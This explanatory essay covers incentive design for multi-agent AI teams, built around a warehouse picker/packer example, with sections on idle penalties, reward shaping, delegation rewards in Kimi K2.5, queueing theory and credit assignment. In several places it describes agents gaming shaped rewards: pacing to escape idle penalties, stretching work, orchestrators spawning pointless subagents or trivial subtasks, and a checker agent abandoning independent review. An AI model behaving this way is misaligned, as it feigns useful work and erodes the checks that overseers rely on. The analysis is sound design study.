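The top row shows Holmström's problem. The picker receives 5 points for a trip that costs it 6, so it stays put and the parcel doesn't ship. In the middle row, every agent receives the full reward. A company can't do this because it can't pay the same ten pounds to two people, but a designer can because the reward is only a number. Each agent then receives the whole value of its effort, and the marginal shares no longer have to add up to one. Many cooperative systems already work like this, so the theorem doesn't apply to them even when effort is costly. In the bottom row, pooling the cost removes the incentive to stay put because each agent bears the same fraction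 of the costs as it receives of the benefits. A delay that reduces the whole team's reward equally is a pooled cost.

Giving each agent the full team reward fixes the shirking but leaves a reason to switch jobs. In both of the first two rows, the packer comes out 5 points ahead of the picker, and the team reward is the same whoever does which job. A picker that expects the packer to fetch the item in its place would do better to go to the packing bench and wait. If both agents reason this way, they end up at the bench with nothing to pack, and the team loses a parcel. That would be role instability in the full sense, and it requires only a shared reward and one role that costs more than the other, with no idle penalty. Pooling the costs removes the incentive to switch as well.

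This prediction comes from arithmetic, and a design like the scripted-partner experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* could test it. The original warehouse couldn't, because walking carried no penalty for its agents and the packer could not save effort by leaving its role.

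## How an idle penalty turns waiting into other work

An agent with a small share of the reward may prefer doing nothing to doing its job. An idle penalty makes doing nothing less attractive without making the job more attractive, so the agent may look for other work that counts as activity. Whether it does depends on exactly what the designer penalizes.

### Step costs, idle penalties and deadlines

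A designer can encourage agents to hurry in several ways. A step penalty deducts reward for every unit of time, whatever the agent does. An idle penalty deducts reward only for time in which the agent does nothing. A deadline deducts nothing for time spent, but work unfinished by the cut-off earns no reward.

Suppose a warehouse run lasts exactly ten minutes, and the packer will have nothing to pack for the next 60 seconds. It can wait or spend that time fetching an item. Ignoring any points for the item itself, the time penalties are as follows.

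| Time penalty | Wait 60 seconds | Fetch an item | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.1 a second | −6 | −6 | None |
| Idle penalty of 0.1 a second | −6 | 0 | 6 points in favour of leaving |
| Deadline at ten minutes | 0 | 0 | None, if the item ships in time either way |

In a run of fixed length, the step penalty takes 60 points off every plan, so it can't favour one over another. The penalty matters when an agent can end the run early. The usual illustration is a grid world from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Hahsler's *MDP* reproduces in code. A robot moves around a board of three rows and four columns with one square walled off. One exit adds 1 point, the exit beside it takes away 1 point, and every other move takes away 0.04. The robot goes where it intends 80 per cent of the time and otherwise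 slips to one side, so it can enter the bad exit by accident.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) works through a robot's best plan under different penalties per move. At a penalty of 0.04, the robot takes a long route to avoid the bad exit. Between about 0.09 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of slipping. Above about 1.63, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one. From the starting corner, the bad exit is four moves away and the good one is five. If the robot never slipped, it would choose the bad exit once the penalty exceeded 2 points per move, because the extra move would then lose more than the 2-point difference between the exits. If the robot instead receives a small reward for every step, its best plan is to avoid both exits and wander forever.

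A per-step penalty could have a similar effect on a team whose run ends when the last order ships. It gives the agents a reason to help a slow agent, but also to ship an order with an item missing if the simulation counts that as finished. The penalty applies whether or not an agent is waiting, however. In the grid world, a robot that bumps into a wall and stays where it is gets the same penalty as one that moves.

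A deadline changes behaviour mostly near the end. An agent whose task needs five minutes gains nothing by starting it with three minutes left, and might do better to take over a colleague's shorter task. The team would often want this too, since the longer task can no longer be finished in time. Earlier on, an agent loses nothing by waiting, as long as it still finishes by the deadline.

### Why a penalty on waiting can change the best plan

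Reward shaping means adding rewards or penalties to guide an agent towards a goal, but the agent may pursue these additions instead. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

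Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a short track. Every leg subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each leg toward the goal. A forward leg therefore gains 2 points and a backward leg loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point from each round trip. If the run has no time limit, the bicycle can eventually collect more than 100 points without reaching the goal.

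Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that avoids this. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following when the agent moves from *s* to *s*′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*a* is the action, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full and the addition is the change in potential. On Klassen's track, the bicycle would gain 3 points for a leg forward and lose 3 for a leg back, so a round trip would earn nothing extra.

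The proof rests on what the addition does to the value of each action. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. With the addition, this becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action available in a situation loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. The theorem is about a single agent, but the same reasoning applies to a team member if its teammates' behaviour stays fixed and it can see the whole situation.

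An idle penalty is not potential-based. Suppose one packer waits at its station for 60 seconds while another walks to the door and back in the same time. Both start and end in the same situation, so any potential-based addition would give them the same total. An idle penalty of 0.1 points a second takes 6 points from the packer that waited and none from the one that walked. If walking has no penalty of its own, pacing now scores higher than standing still, although it achieves nothing.

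The penalty won't always change the best plan. For example, if the agent would lose 6 points by waiting and 8 by doing something else, waiting is still better. But a designer who adds such a penalty no longer has the theorem's guarantee, and has to check what the agent could do instead of waiting.

A potential can encourage progress without this side effect. An item could have a higher potential in the staging area than on the shelf, so agents would receive some reward for moving it before the order ships. An agent that carried the item back would lose the same amount. Klassen notes that a good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from each situation. Such a potential would help agents learn sooner that fetching leads to shipping, but it wouldn't make them prefer their assigned roles if the original reward didn't.

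### A shared reward and an idle penalty together

A small model shows how the two incentives interact. Suppose *n* agents split the value V of a joint result equally. An agent can add a fraction *d* of that value at a cost *c* to itself, which earns it

(V/n)d − c.

If the agent idles, it receives −λ, where λ is the idle penalty. Let V be 12 and let the team have three members, each of whom receives a third of the value the agent adds. Doing its own job adds the full 12 (*d* = 1) and subtracts 5 from the agent's payoff. Off-role work adds 3 (*d* = 0.25) and subtracts 1.5.

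| The agent's choice | Payoff with no penalty | Payoff with λ = 0.75 | Payoff with λ = 5 | Team's gain after the agent's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own job | −1 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| Off-role work | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Idling | 0 | −0.75 | −5 | 0 |

With no penalty, the agent idles. Doing its own job would add 12 points for the team and take 5 from the agent, a net gain of 7. But the agent would receive only 4 of the 12 points, so it would lose 1 point by working. This is the free-riding that Holmström's theory predicts, and the shared reward is enough to cause it.

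With a penalty of 0.75, off-role work becomes the best choice. Raising the penalty further doesn't move the agent to its own job, because the penalty plays no part in the comparison between the two kinds of work. The difference between them is

(V/n)(1 − 0.25) − (5 − 1.5) = 3 − 3.5 = −0.5,

and λ doesn't appear in it. Any penalty below 0.5 leaves the agent idle, and any penalty above 0.5 sends it to the off-role work.

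The penalty replaces shirking with role instability. The team now gains 1.5 points instead of nothing, but it would gain 5.5 more if the agent did its own job. A designer who only compared output before and after the penalty might miss this shortfall and conclude that the penalty had worked.

The gain also depends on the off-role work being useful. Suppose the agent can walk up and down, which counts as activity but adds nothing to the result and carries a reward of −0.2. With an idle penalty of 0.75, walking is the agent's best option on the list, but it leaves the team 0.2 points worse off than if the agent had idled. An idle penalty favours whichever activity gives the agent the highest net reward, even if that activity isn't useful.

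An idle penalty can stop shirking when the agent's own job already gives it a higher net reward than off-role work. If doing the job subtracted 4.4 from the agent's reward instead of 5, the net reward would be −0.4, and a penalty of 0.75 would lead the agent to do its job rather than off-role work. If the software blocked off-role work and pointless walking, a penalty above 1 would be enough even with the original deduction of 5.

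The size of each agent's share matters more. In a team of two, an agent would receive 6 points for doing its own job and net 1, compared with nothing for off-role work or idling, so it would do its own job even without an idling penalty. The same is true if every agent receives the full 12 points.

All of this assumes that working subtracts something from the agent's net reward. If it subtracts nothing, the agent gets 4 for doing its own job and 1 for off-role work, and the penalty is unnecessary. The model also doesn't describe the packer in the warehouse experiment, which had an individual reward and often had no work of its own to do.

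### When waiting is the job

When its staging area is empty, a packer's job is to be ready for the next item. An idle penalty has no bad behaviour to correct here, so it can only push the packer towards doing something else.

Suppose the off-role work in the model still adds 3 points to the team's result and takes 1.5 points from the agent who does it, but there is now a 50 per cent chance that an item will arrive while the agent is away, and the delay would lose the team 9 points. The expected loss from the delay is 4.5 points, so the team is worse off by 3 points if the agent leaves (3 − 1.5 − 4.5 = −3). The agent receives a third of the gain and bears a third of the expected loss, so leaving gives it a net 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2 points. It therefore stays when there is no idle penalty, which is better for the team, but leaves when the penalty is above 2 points.

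A higher penalty is therefore harmful in this case, because it can outweigh a shared reward that was giving the agent the right incentive. Companies can make the same mistake with people. "Organizations put pressures on employees to seem busy," the management researcher Andrew Brodsky says in *Planning for Idle Time and Interruptions*, from the McCombs School of Business, but he adds that employers need people to be available when something unexpected comes up.

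One way to avoid the problem is to penalize idle time only while the agent has work waiting. A packer would then lose points for ignoring a full staging area but not for standing beside an empty one. This would have been easy in the warehouse simulation, which already counted the items in the staging area.

A designer can also reward waiting. In *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams*, five firefighting and rescue agents worked at two sites. Each agent earned a bonus for idling and lost reward for taking a job far below its ability. Both amounts were much smaller than the reward for finishing the work, so an agent couldn't do well by idling while work remained.

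Over 500 trials, agents with the idling bonus left about 71 per cent of their capability unused, compared with about 2.5 per cent for agents without it. The bonus didn't slow the team down unless the penalty for moving to another site was high. Some of the unused capability may come from time after the last task was done, since agents without the bonus had no reason to stop. But agents also rested during the operation. One strong firefighter worked on the serious fires and stood by once only a minor one was left, and another agent idled while its colleagues finished the remaining tasks.

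The same scheme also penalized agents for changing sites. An agent could have avoided this penalty by going idle at the other site before starting work there, so the designers allowed agents to idle only at their current site.

In the three-action model, a reassignment penalty can make an agent prefer its own job to off-role work. An idle penalty can't, because it only lowers the payoff of idling. Suppose the agent loses 0.6 points for switching to a colleague's task and 1.2 for idling. Off-role work then pays −1.1 and idling −1.2, so its own job, at −1, is the best choice. The idle penalty is still needed to make the agent work at all. But a reassignment penalty that is too high can keep agents from moving when they are needed elsewhere, as it did in the firefighting team.

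### Rewards for keeping colleagues busy

Developers of language-model agents have faced a related problem in training agents to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that can work alone or split a task among subagents it creates. During training, such an orchestrator can fall into what the report calls serial collapse, where it does everything itself even though it could have subagents work in parallel.

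Moonshot's remedy was to reward delegation directly. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = w₁ × (subagents created) + w₂ × (subtasks finished) + performance

The terms in brackets are scores based on those activities, and performance measures how well the system did the whole task. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much the additions matter.

Rewarding an agent for creating subagents, like penalising it for idling, encourages activity for its own sake. An orchestrator can raise its score for parallel work by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully or improving the result, which *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism. The reward for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this, since subagents given impossible or meaningless subtasks should finish fewer of them. But an orchestrator could still collect that reward by assigning trivial subtasks that always succeed.

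Moonshot therefore reduced the weights on both added reward terms to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only performance counted. The terms encouraged the orchestrator to try parallel work long enough to discover when it helped, and were phased out before they could determine its final goal. Potential-based shaping is harmless even if it stays in place. Phasing out the terms is a less certain safeguard, because the orchestrator could keep a habit it picked up early if the habit didn't lower its final score.

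In training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad searches, the finished system responded up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. These results suggest that much of the parallel work was useful, but they don't isolate the effect of the temporary rewards.

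Moonshot also limited time in a way that doesn't penalise every idle subagent. It counted critical steps, which are the steps on the longest path through the task:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage *t* + steps of the slowest subagent in stage *t*)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to hand out work, and three subagents then need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The stage takes 11 critical steps, although the agents take 21 steps in total. The subagent that finishes after 4 steps waits for the other two, but its waiting adds no critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work into pieces of 6, 7 and 7 steps, the stage takes 8 critical steps. Creating a fourth subagent to do pointless work doesn't reduce that number. A limit on critical steps therefore discourages delays that hold up the result, but not harmless waiting.

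It is hard to know how common such rewards are in commercial systems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, describes Kimi as the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained this way. At the time of the survey, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly described how their coding products use several agents, but hadn't disclosed whether they trained the agents to coordinate.

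### People with nothing to do

People sometimes avoid idleness even when no one penalises them for it. In *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness*, Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010) let some participants choose between waiting and walking to a distant location, and assigned others to do one or the other. *A Busy Bee is a Happy Be*, a summary of the study, explains that participants who could choose tended to wait when they had no reason to walk, but more of them walked when offered candy for it. People who had been busy were happier afterwards than people who had been idle, even when they had no choice.

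The researchers concluded that people dread idleness but need a reason to be busy, and that even a specious reason will do. According to The Psychologist, they suggested that people could make idle housekeepers happier by letting in some mice to deal with. They also pointed to airports that lengthened the walk to the luggage carousel so that passengers spent less time standing around.

People, then, may already feel something like the model's idling penalty, λ, and an excuse to do other work may be enough to make them choose it over waiting. A walk to the luggage carousel does no harm, but a warehouse worker who leaves an empty packing bench for the same reason might miss the next item. The study measured choices and mood rather than output, so it can't show how often this would hurt a team. There is also little reason to expect a software agent to avoid waiting unless its reward, instructions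 or training discourages it.

People can also avoid idle time without leaving their role, by making their own work last longer. In experiments reported in *The downside of downtime* (2018), Brodsky and Teresa Amabile found that people who expected to have nothing to do after a task worked more slowly. They also surveyed American workers and found that people in every type of occupation often had idle time they hadn't chosen. They estimated that employers paid about $100 billion in wages for this time.

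Participants who expected idle time after a task slowed down as they neared the end, whereas people usually speed up as a deadline approaches. Brodsky and Amabile call this slowdown the deadtime effect. The participants seemed to think little about the idle time while it was far off and to avoid it more as it came closer.

An idle penalty could produce the same behaviour in an artificial agent that controls its own speed. A packer that receives one item a minute and needs 20 seconds to pack it loses 4 points a minute while it waits. If it stretches the packing to a full minute, it ships just as many items and loses nothing. In the log, the packer would appear always busy and never leave its role, and the designer might not notice the lost capacity until several items arrived at once.

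In the last of Brodsky and Amabile's studies, people slowed down less when they expected to be able to use the free time for leisure, such as browsing the internet. Making idle time less unpleasant reduced the incentive to avoid it. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is removing the penalty for time when it has nothing to do.

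## When leaving a role helps the team and when it hurts

When a packer with nothing to pack leaves to fetch an item, the team's output can rise, fall or stay the same. The effect depends mainly on whether the packer brings in an item that would otherwise still be on the shelf, and on whether packing suffers in the meantime.

### The same trips, different output

Suppose picking an item takes 60 seconds and packing it takes 20, whichever agent does the work. If both agents keep to their roles, the picker brings in 60 items an hour and the packer ships them all. The packer works for 20 minutes of the hour and waits for the other 40.

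If changing jobs takes no time, the packer can spend those 40 minutes fetching and packing extra items. Every two minutes, the picker brings in two items and the packer brings in one, which leaves the packer 60 seconds to pack all three. Neither agent is idle, and the team ships 90 items an hour. The packer is sometimes at the shelves when the picker returns, so an item may wait 20 seconds in the staging area, but the packer always catches up.

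A packer could make just as many trips and add nothing. If it always goes for an item that the picker is already fetching, each item it delivers is one fewer for the picker to deliver. The same 60 items reach the staging area, and the packer has only used its spare time for extra walking.

Output falls once the packer picks so much that it has too little time to pack. In the extreme case, it intercepts every item and the picker always comes back empty-handed. The packer then spends 80 seconds on each item and ships 45 an hour, fewer than if it had stayed at its station.

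The last column below gives the packer's score under the original experiment's written rule, which awards ten points for any operation and deducts 0.1 points for each idle second.

| What the packer does | Trips an hour | Items shipped an hour | Packer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its role | 0 | 60 | 360 |
| Fetches items that the picker isn't after | 30 | 90 | 1,200 |
| Beats the picker to half its items | 30 | 60 | 840 |
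| Beats the picker to every item | 45 | 45 | 900 |

Thirty trips can add 30 items or none, so a count of off-role actions can't show whether they helped the team without a measure of output, which the original experiment lacked. The packer's score is also a poor guide. It is highest when the trips are useful, but a packer that cuts the team's output by a quarter still scores two and a half times as much as one that keeps to its role. If each agent received ten points for every item shipped, with no idle penalty, the packer would have no reason to prefer the last row to the first.

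These figures assume that both agents can pick at once. Huang and colleagues allowed only one agent at each stage, and under a strict reading of that rule the picker has to stop whenever the packer picks. If both pick at the same speed, no more than 60 items an hour can leave the shelves, and the packer can't raise output by picking while the picker is willing to work.

A packer that picks faster could help even under this rule. If it does both jobs while the picker stands aside, it ships 45 items an hour at 60 seconds a pick, 60 at 40 seconds and 72 at 30 seconds. But if the packer is that fast, the designer has probably assigned the roles the wrong way round. Picking full-time at 30 seconds a pick, it could pick 120 items an hour, and the team would ship them all if the picker could pack equally fast. The team ships more by swapping roles than by leaving both jobs to the packer as long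 as the picker can pack an item in under 50 seconds.

### Workers who can do either job

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, this is a problem of assigning flexible workers to stations. In *Server Assignment Policies for Maximizing the Steady-State Throughput of Finite Queueing Systems*, Andradóttir, Ayhan and Down (2001) looked for the assignments that get the most work through a system with limited waiting space. They showed that if the speed of work depends only on the station, or only on the worker, every policy that avoids idling is optimal.

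The warehouse example shows why. Each item needs 80 seconds of work whoever does it, and two agents supply 7,200 seconds an hour between them, enough for 90 items. How they divide the work doesn't matter as long as they waste no time. If the packer did everything one and a half times as fast as the picker, the two would supply the equivalent of 9,000 seconds of the picker's work an hour, enough for 112.5 items, and the division of work still wouldn't matter.

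Which agent does which job matters when each is better at a different one. Suppose the picker needs 60 seconds for either job, while the packer needs 20 seconds to pack and 120 to pick.

| How they divide the work | Idle time an hour | Items shipped an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each does only its own job | 40 minutes | 60 |
| Each does its own job first, and the packer picks in its spare time | None | About 77 |
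| The packer only picks, and the picker packs and picks in its spare time | None | 45 |

Of the two arrangements that keep the agents busy for the whole hour, one ships far more than fixed roles and the other ships far less. A designer who judged the team by idle time would still rank fixed roles last.

The 2001 result also assumes that workers can move between stations in negligible time, that each works on one job at a time, and that several can work together on one job. The last assumption matters because a worker sometimes has nothing to do at their own station, and joining a colleague is then the only alternative to idling. But a second agent doesn't speed up some jobs, such as carrying a keyboard. If agents in a warehouse can't share a pick, the packer may have no useful way to avoid idling.

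Andradóttir, Ayhan and Down (2013) worked out what two workers at two stations should do when sharing a job is inefficient. If one worker is faster at both stations, that worker should divide their time between the stations. Otherwise, each should concentrate on the station where they are the faster of the two. They should work together only when one would otherwise be idle, because the second station has run out of work or because the first has nowhere to put what it finishes. Even then, idling is better if working together is inefficient enough. For a picker and a packer who are each better at their own job, this means keeping fixed roles except when one of them would otherwise be idle.

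Changing jobs can also take time. Suppose the packer in the first example loses 40 seconds each time it changes to picking and back. Each extra item then takes 120 seconds (60 to pick, 20 to pack and 40 lost), so the packer can add 20 items an hour instead of 30. If it picks three items per trip, it can add about 26, but it will be away for more than three and a half minutes each time, and the staging area will need room for everything the picker brings back while it is gone.

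Isik (2015), in *Optimal control of queueing systems with non-collaborating servers*, studied this trade-off for workers who can't share a job. When switching has a cost, the most profitable policy for a simple two-station line has two thresholds. Roughly, a worker changes jobs when the queue reaches one level and changes back at another. The thresholds depend on the switching cost and the room between the stations. For example, the packer might leave when the staging area is empty and return only once three items are waiting.

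Switching time need not reduce capacity much if there is enough room for work to wait. In another paper, Andradóttir, Ayhan and Down allowed for random switching times and found that workers who rotate between jobs can bring a network arbitrarily close to an upper limit on its capacity. In the example, longer and longer visits to the shelves would bring the packer's extra output back towards 30 items an hour, but items would also wait longer to ship.

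### Bucket brigades

Some production lines work well without assigning anyone to a station. In a bucket brigade, workers stay in the same order along the line, and each carries one item forward, doing whatever work it needs next. When the last worker finishes an item, they walk back and take over the item of the worker behind them. That worker does the same, and so on until the first worker starts a new item.

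Bartholdi and Eisenstein (1996), in *A Production Line that Balances Itself*, showed that a stable division of work emerges if the workers stand in order from slowest to fastest, wherever they happen to start. A line with two workers shows how. Let v₁ be the first worker's speed and v₂ the second's, and let *x* be the fraction of the work already done when the second takes over an item. The second worker needs (1 − x)/v₂ to finish it. In that time, the first worker completes this fraction of the next item:

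x′ = (v₁/v₂)(1 − x)

That is where the next handover takes place. If the second worker is twice as fast and the first handover comes at 0.6, the following ones come at 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching one third. The slower worker ends up doing a third of each item, although nobody calculated that share in advance. If the faster worker goes first, the handover point swings more widely each time, until the first worker catches up with the second and has to wait.

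This calculation assumes that the workers keep a steady pace, that one can take over from another at any point in the job, and that walking back takes almost no time. An unfinished garment or a half-filled box may be easy to hand over, but a language-model agent's half-finished reasoning may not be, because the next agent might have to reread everything before continuing.

A packer makes much the same handover when it takes an item from a picker returning from the shelves. If the picker immediately goes back for the next item, the team saves some time. But if the picker had only just reached the shelf when the packer took the item, the picker has wasted a trip. The two agents in the original experiment had no shared rule for who should turn back.

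Bartholdi and Eisenstein, in *Bucket Brigades*, report that pick rates among human order-pickers rose by more than 30 per cent when the method was introduced in the warehouses of a major chain retailer. They see it as a replacement for zone-picking, where each worker collects items only from an assigned area. Flexible work can clearly beat fixed areas, but these workers followed a common rule, so the result doesn't show that workers would reach the same arrangement if each looked for the task that paid best.

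### Paying for help

Employers can use pay to encourage workers to help one another or to specialise. In *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, Itoh (1991) modelled workers who each choose how hard to work at their own task and how much to help with a colleague's. Luck affects the results of both tasks, and the employer can influence the workers only through pay. Paying someone for a colleague's results encourages them to help, but it also makes their income depend on the colleague's luck.

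Itoh found a condition under which teamwork is the better choice, and also found that the employer wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork. A simple example suggests why a little help can be worse than none. Suppose each unit of help adds 6 points to the team's result and takes 4 points' worth of effort, for a gain of 2. To get any help, the employer has to tie the helper's pay to the colleague's results, and the helper wants 8 points for taking on that risk. One unit of help then leaves the team 6 points worse off, four units break even, and ten leave it 12 points better off.

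An artificial agent that maximises its expected reward doesn't need compensation for risk. But changeover time has a similar effect, because the packer loses the same 40 seconds whether it fetches one item or five. A designer might therefore do better to let the packer make a few long visits to the shelves, or none, than to encourage short visits whenever it is free.

An employer who rewards help also has to consider what the helper will stop doing. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure, and spend more time on the basic skills being tested.

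In the simplest version of the model, a worker spends *t*₁ on one task and *t*₂ on another, and finds it equally tiring to spend more time on either. If the two tasks pay α₁ and α₂ per unit of attention, the worker does some of both only if

α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂),

where C′ is the burden of a little more work. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any positive α₁ draws all of the worker's attention to the first. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why people who hire a builder to remodel their home rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time. The builder might hurry and neglect the details, which are harder to specify in a contract.

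The same thing can happen when the employer measures both tasks but sets the wrong rewards. In the warehouse, where every operation earns ten points, the packer earns 30 points a minute when it packs and 10 when it picks. It earns the most by packing whenever it can and picking only in a lull, which suits the team. Suppose a designer notices that picking is the bottleneck and raises the reward for a pick to 40 points. Picking now earns the packer 40 points a minute, so it will leave its station even when the staging area is full.

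This can happen even when effort isn't unpleasant, because the packer's time in a run is limited and each minute at the shelves is taken from packing. But a fixed wage may not work as well for artificial agents as for people. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. A language-model agent may also follow its instructions without any reward, but an agent that learns only from rewards could learn nothing if every action earned the same.

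An employer can also get a worker to focus on a task by making other tasks less attractive or forbidding them. Holmström and Milgrom find that restrictions are most useful when the employer can't measure the main job well. A salesperson on commission already has a reason to sell, so the employer can let them run personal errands during the day. That freedom is riskier to give an office worker whose performance is hard to judge. Similarly, a packer with a good reward for packing may need fewer restrictions than an agent whose job is to spot unusual problems.

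The model also implies that the employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task, because both would then bear the risk of a bad result. This seems to conflict with Itoh's case for teamwork, but Holmström and Milgrom assume that the two workers are identical and that the employer can divide many small tasks between them freely. In that setting, helping offers no advantage that could make up for the added risk.

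### When people back up their teammates

In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) ran a laboratory experiment to test whether people who help their teammates neglect their own work. They put 272 students into 68 teams of four and gave each team half an hour to defend a restricted zone in a computer simulation. Each member was responsible for one quarter of the area but could also deal with enemies in a teammate's quarter. Teams lost points for every second an enemy stayed in the zone and could win $40 based on their joint performance.

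Each team faced 144 enemies, split either evenly, with 36 per member, or unevenly, with 72 for one member and 24 for each of the others. When the split was even, members who gave a designated teammate more help let more enemies through in their own areas, but the researchers found no significant link when that teammate had the heavier load.

The evidence for this is moderate. The researchers controlled how much work each member had, but not how much anyone helped, so other differences between the teams could explain part of the pattern. The pattern also appears only when the two kinds of team are considered separately. Across all 68 teams, more help went with less neglect, probably because most of the help came from people who had only 24 enemies of their own.

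The teams then had ten minutes to plan before they played again. Members who had received a lot of help in the first round dealt with fewer enemies in the second than those who had received less, after the researchers allowed for their earlier results and their new workload. The link was strong only when a teammate could see how much work the member had. On average, these members still improved from about 31 enemies to 36, so the help seems to have slowed their improvement.

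Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) also found limits to the value of helping, in a study of 69 student teams that completed several rounds of a simulation. According to their 2011 summary for Social Science Space, help improved performance most in the early rounds, while people were still learning their jobs, and when one member had more work than they could handle. Monitoring teammates' performance takes less effort than stepping in, and its effects were more consistently positive.

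Like the teammates with 24 enemies each, the packer with 40 spare minutes an hour can help a busier colleague without neglecting much of its own work. If packing also took 60 seconds, both agents would be busy all the time, and the packer could pick only by packing less. A designer could therefore let agents help only when their own queue is short and a colleague's is long.

How a team is paid affects how much its members help each other. Barnes and co-authors (2011) compared rewards based only on the group's performance with a mix of group and individual rewards. People with the mixed rewards worked faster but less accurately, and they focused more on their own work and helped their teammates less. The additional help under purely shared rewards might benefit a team with an uneven workload but distract one whose members are all busy.

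### Roles that need to stay separate

Higher team output, the best reason so far for an agent to leave its role, isn't enough when the roles exist to keep two jobs apart. A company may have one employee request a payment and another approve it, so that neither can send money alone. A publisher has someone other than the author check a manuscript, because authors tend to miss their own mistakes. For the same reason, a team of software agents may use one agent to write code and another to test it.

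Suppose an author agent writes ten reports an hour, one of which contains a serious error. A checker reads all ten and catches 80 per cent of the errors, which the author then corrects. If the checker starts writing as well, the two produce 15 reports an hour, but each now checks its own work and catches only 20 per cent of its errors.

| Arrangement | Reports an hour | Correct reports | Reports with an error |
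|---|---|---|---|
| One writes, the other checks | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Both write and check their own work | 15 | 13.8 | 1.2 |

When the checker abandons its role, it adds four correct reports an hour and one with an error. That might be worthwhile for restaurant summaries, but for drug doses or bank transfers, one error could easily do more harm than four correct results do good. The checker's help would then count as role instability even though output rose by half, as long as the measure of performance includes the harm from errors. The change will look like an improvement if only finished reports are counted.

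Even counting errors doesn't measure every benefit of keeping roles separate. A checker that helped write a report may share the author's mistaken assumptions and miss errors that a fresh reader would catch. A second signature on a payment is valuable even in a year when nobody tries to steal. And once agents change jobs freely, an auditor can no longer tell from their role names who checked what.

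Holmström and Milgrom's model offers another reason to separate writing from checking. It implies that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to another. Finished reports are easy to count, but a careless check that finds nothing looks the same as a careful check of a report with no errors. An agent that earned points for both would tend to write more and check less. If the jobs are separate, the designer can reward the author for its output without tempting the checker to neglect its work. The model is about how workers divide their attention, though, and doesn't address the value of an independent reader.

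When a checker has no work waiting, it can read a report more closely or check another author's work. Neither task requires it to write anything it will later have to judge.

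## Learning from one team reward: credit assignment and lazy agents

The agents in the warehouse example knew the payoffs and chose the best option. Trained agents have to learn by trial and error what earns reward, and a team reward can lead them to leave their roles while they learn, even if neither working nor idling is penalized. After each attempt, an agent receives a number that measures how well the team did but doesn't show who was responsible. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the joint result.

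### How agents learn from a shared reward

An agent's policy, πᵢ, sets how likely it is to take each action *aᵢ* after observing *oᵢ*. Many training methods adjust the policy with a policy-gradient update:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η (R − b) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

θᵢ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and ∇log πᵢ is the change to them that would make the action more likely. The step size η controls how far these numbers move. R is the reward and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts. An agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward above the baseline, and less likely to repeat those that led to a reward below it.

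With a team reward, R − b is the same number for every agent, so the update reinforces whatever each agent did when the team succeeded, including actions that made no difference or hindered the team.

Suppose a planner and a solver train on 20 mathematics problems and both receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Early in training, the solver is bad at working from a plan. The team gets half the problems right, so relative to the average reward, each correct answer counts for +0.5 and each wrong one for −0.5.

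| What the planner did | Runs | Correct | Total reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a plan for the solver | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| Answered the problem itself | 10 | 6 | +1 |

The planner becomes more likely to do the solver's job, although neither agent has any reason to avoid work. The team benefits at first, since six correct answers are better than four. But if the solver now receives few plans to practise on, the team may settle at six when the solver could have learned to get nine out of ten right from a plan.

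The solver can also pick up a bad habit by luck. Suppose that in the ten runs where the planner answered, the solver copied the answer nine times and reworked it once, without ever changing the result. If the reworked answer was one of the four wrong ones, copying receives 6 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = +1.5 and reworking receives −0.5. Over enough runs, these accidents cancel out, because actions that don't affect the reward are followed by the same reward on average. But training uses limited samples, so some of them remain.

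The solver's habit comes from noise, which better credit assignment can reduce, but the planner's habit comes from a real difference in the team's results, given how well the solver currently works.

Zhang's survey of reinforcement learning for agent teams argues that credit becomes harder to assign as runs get longer, because one final reward covers more decisions. The argument is informal, but it fits teams of language-model agents, which may exchange many messages before answering.

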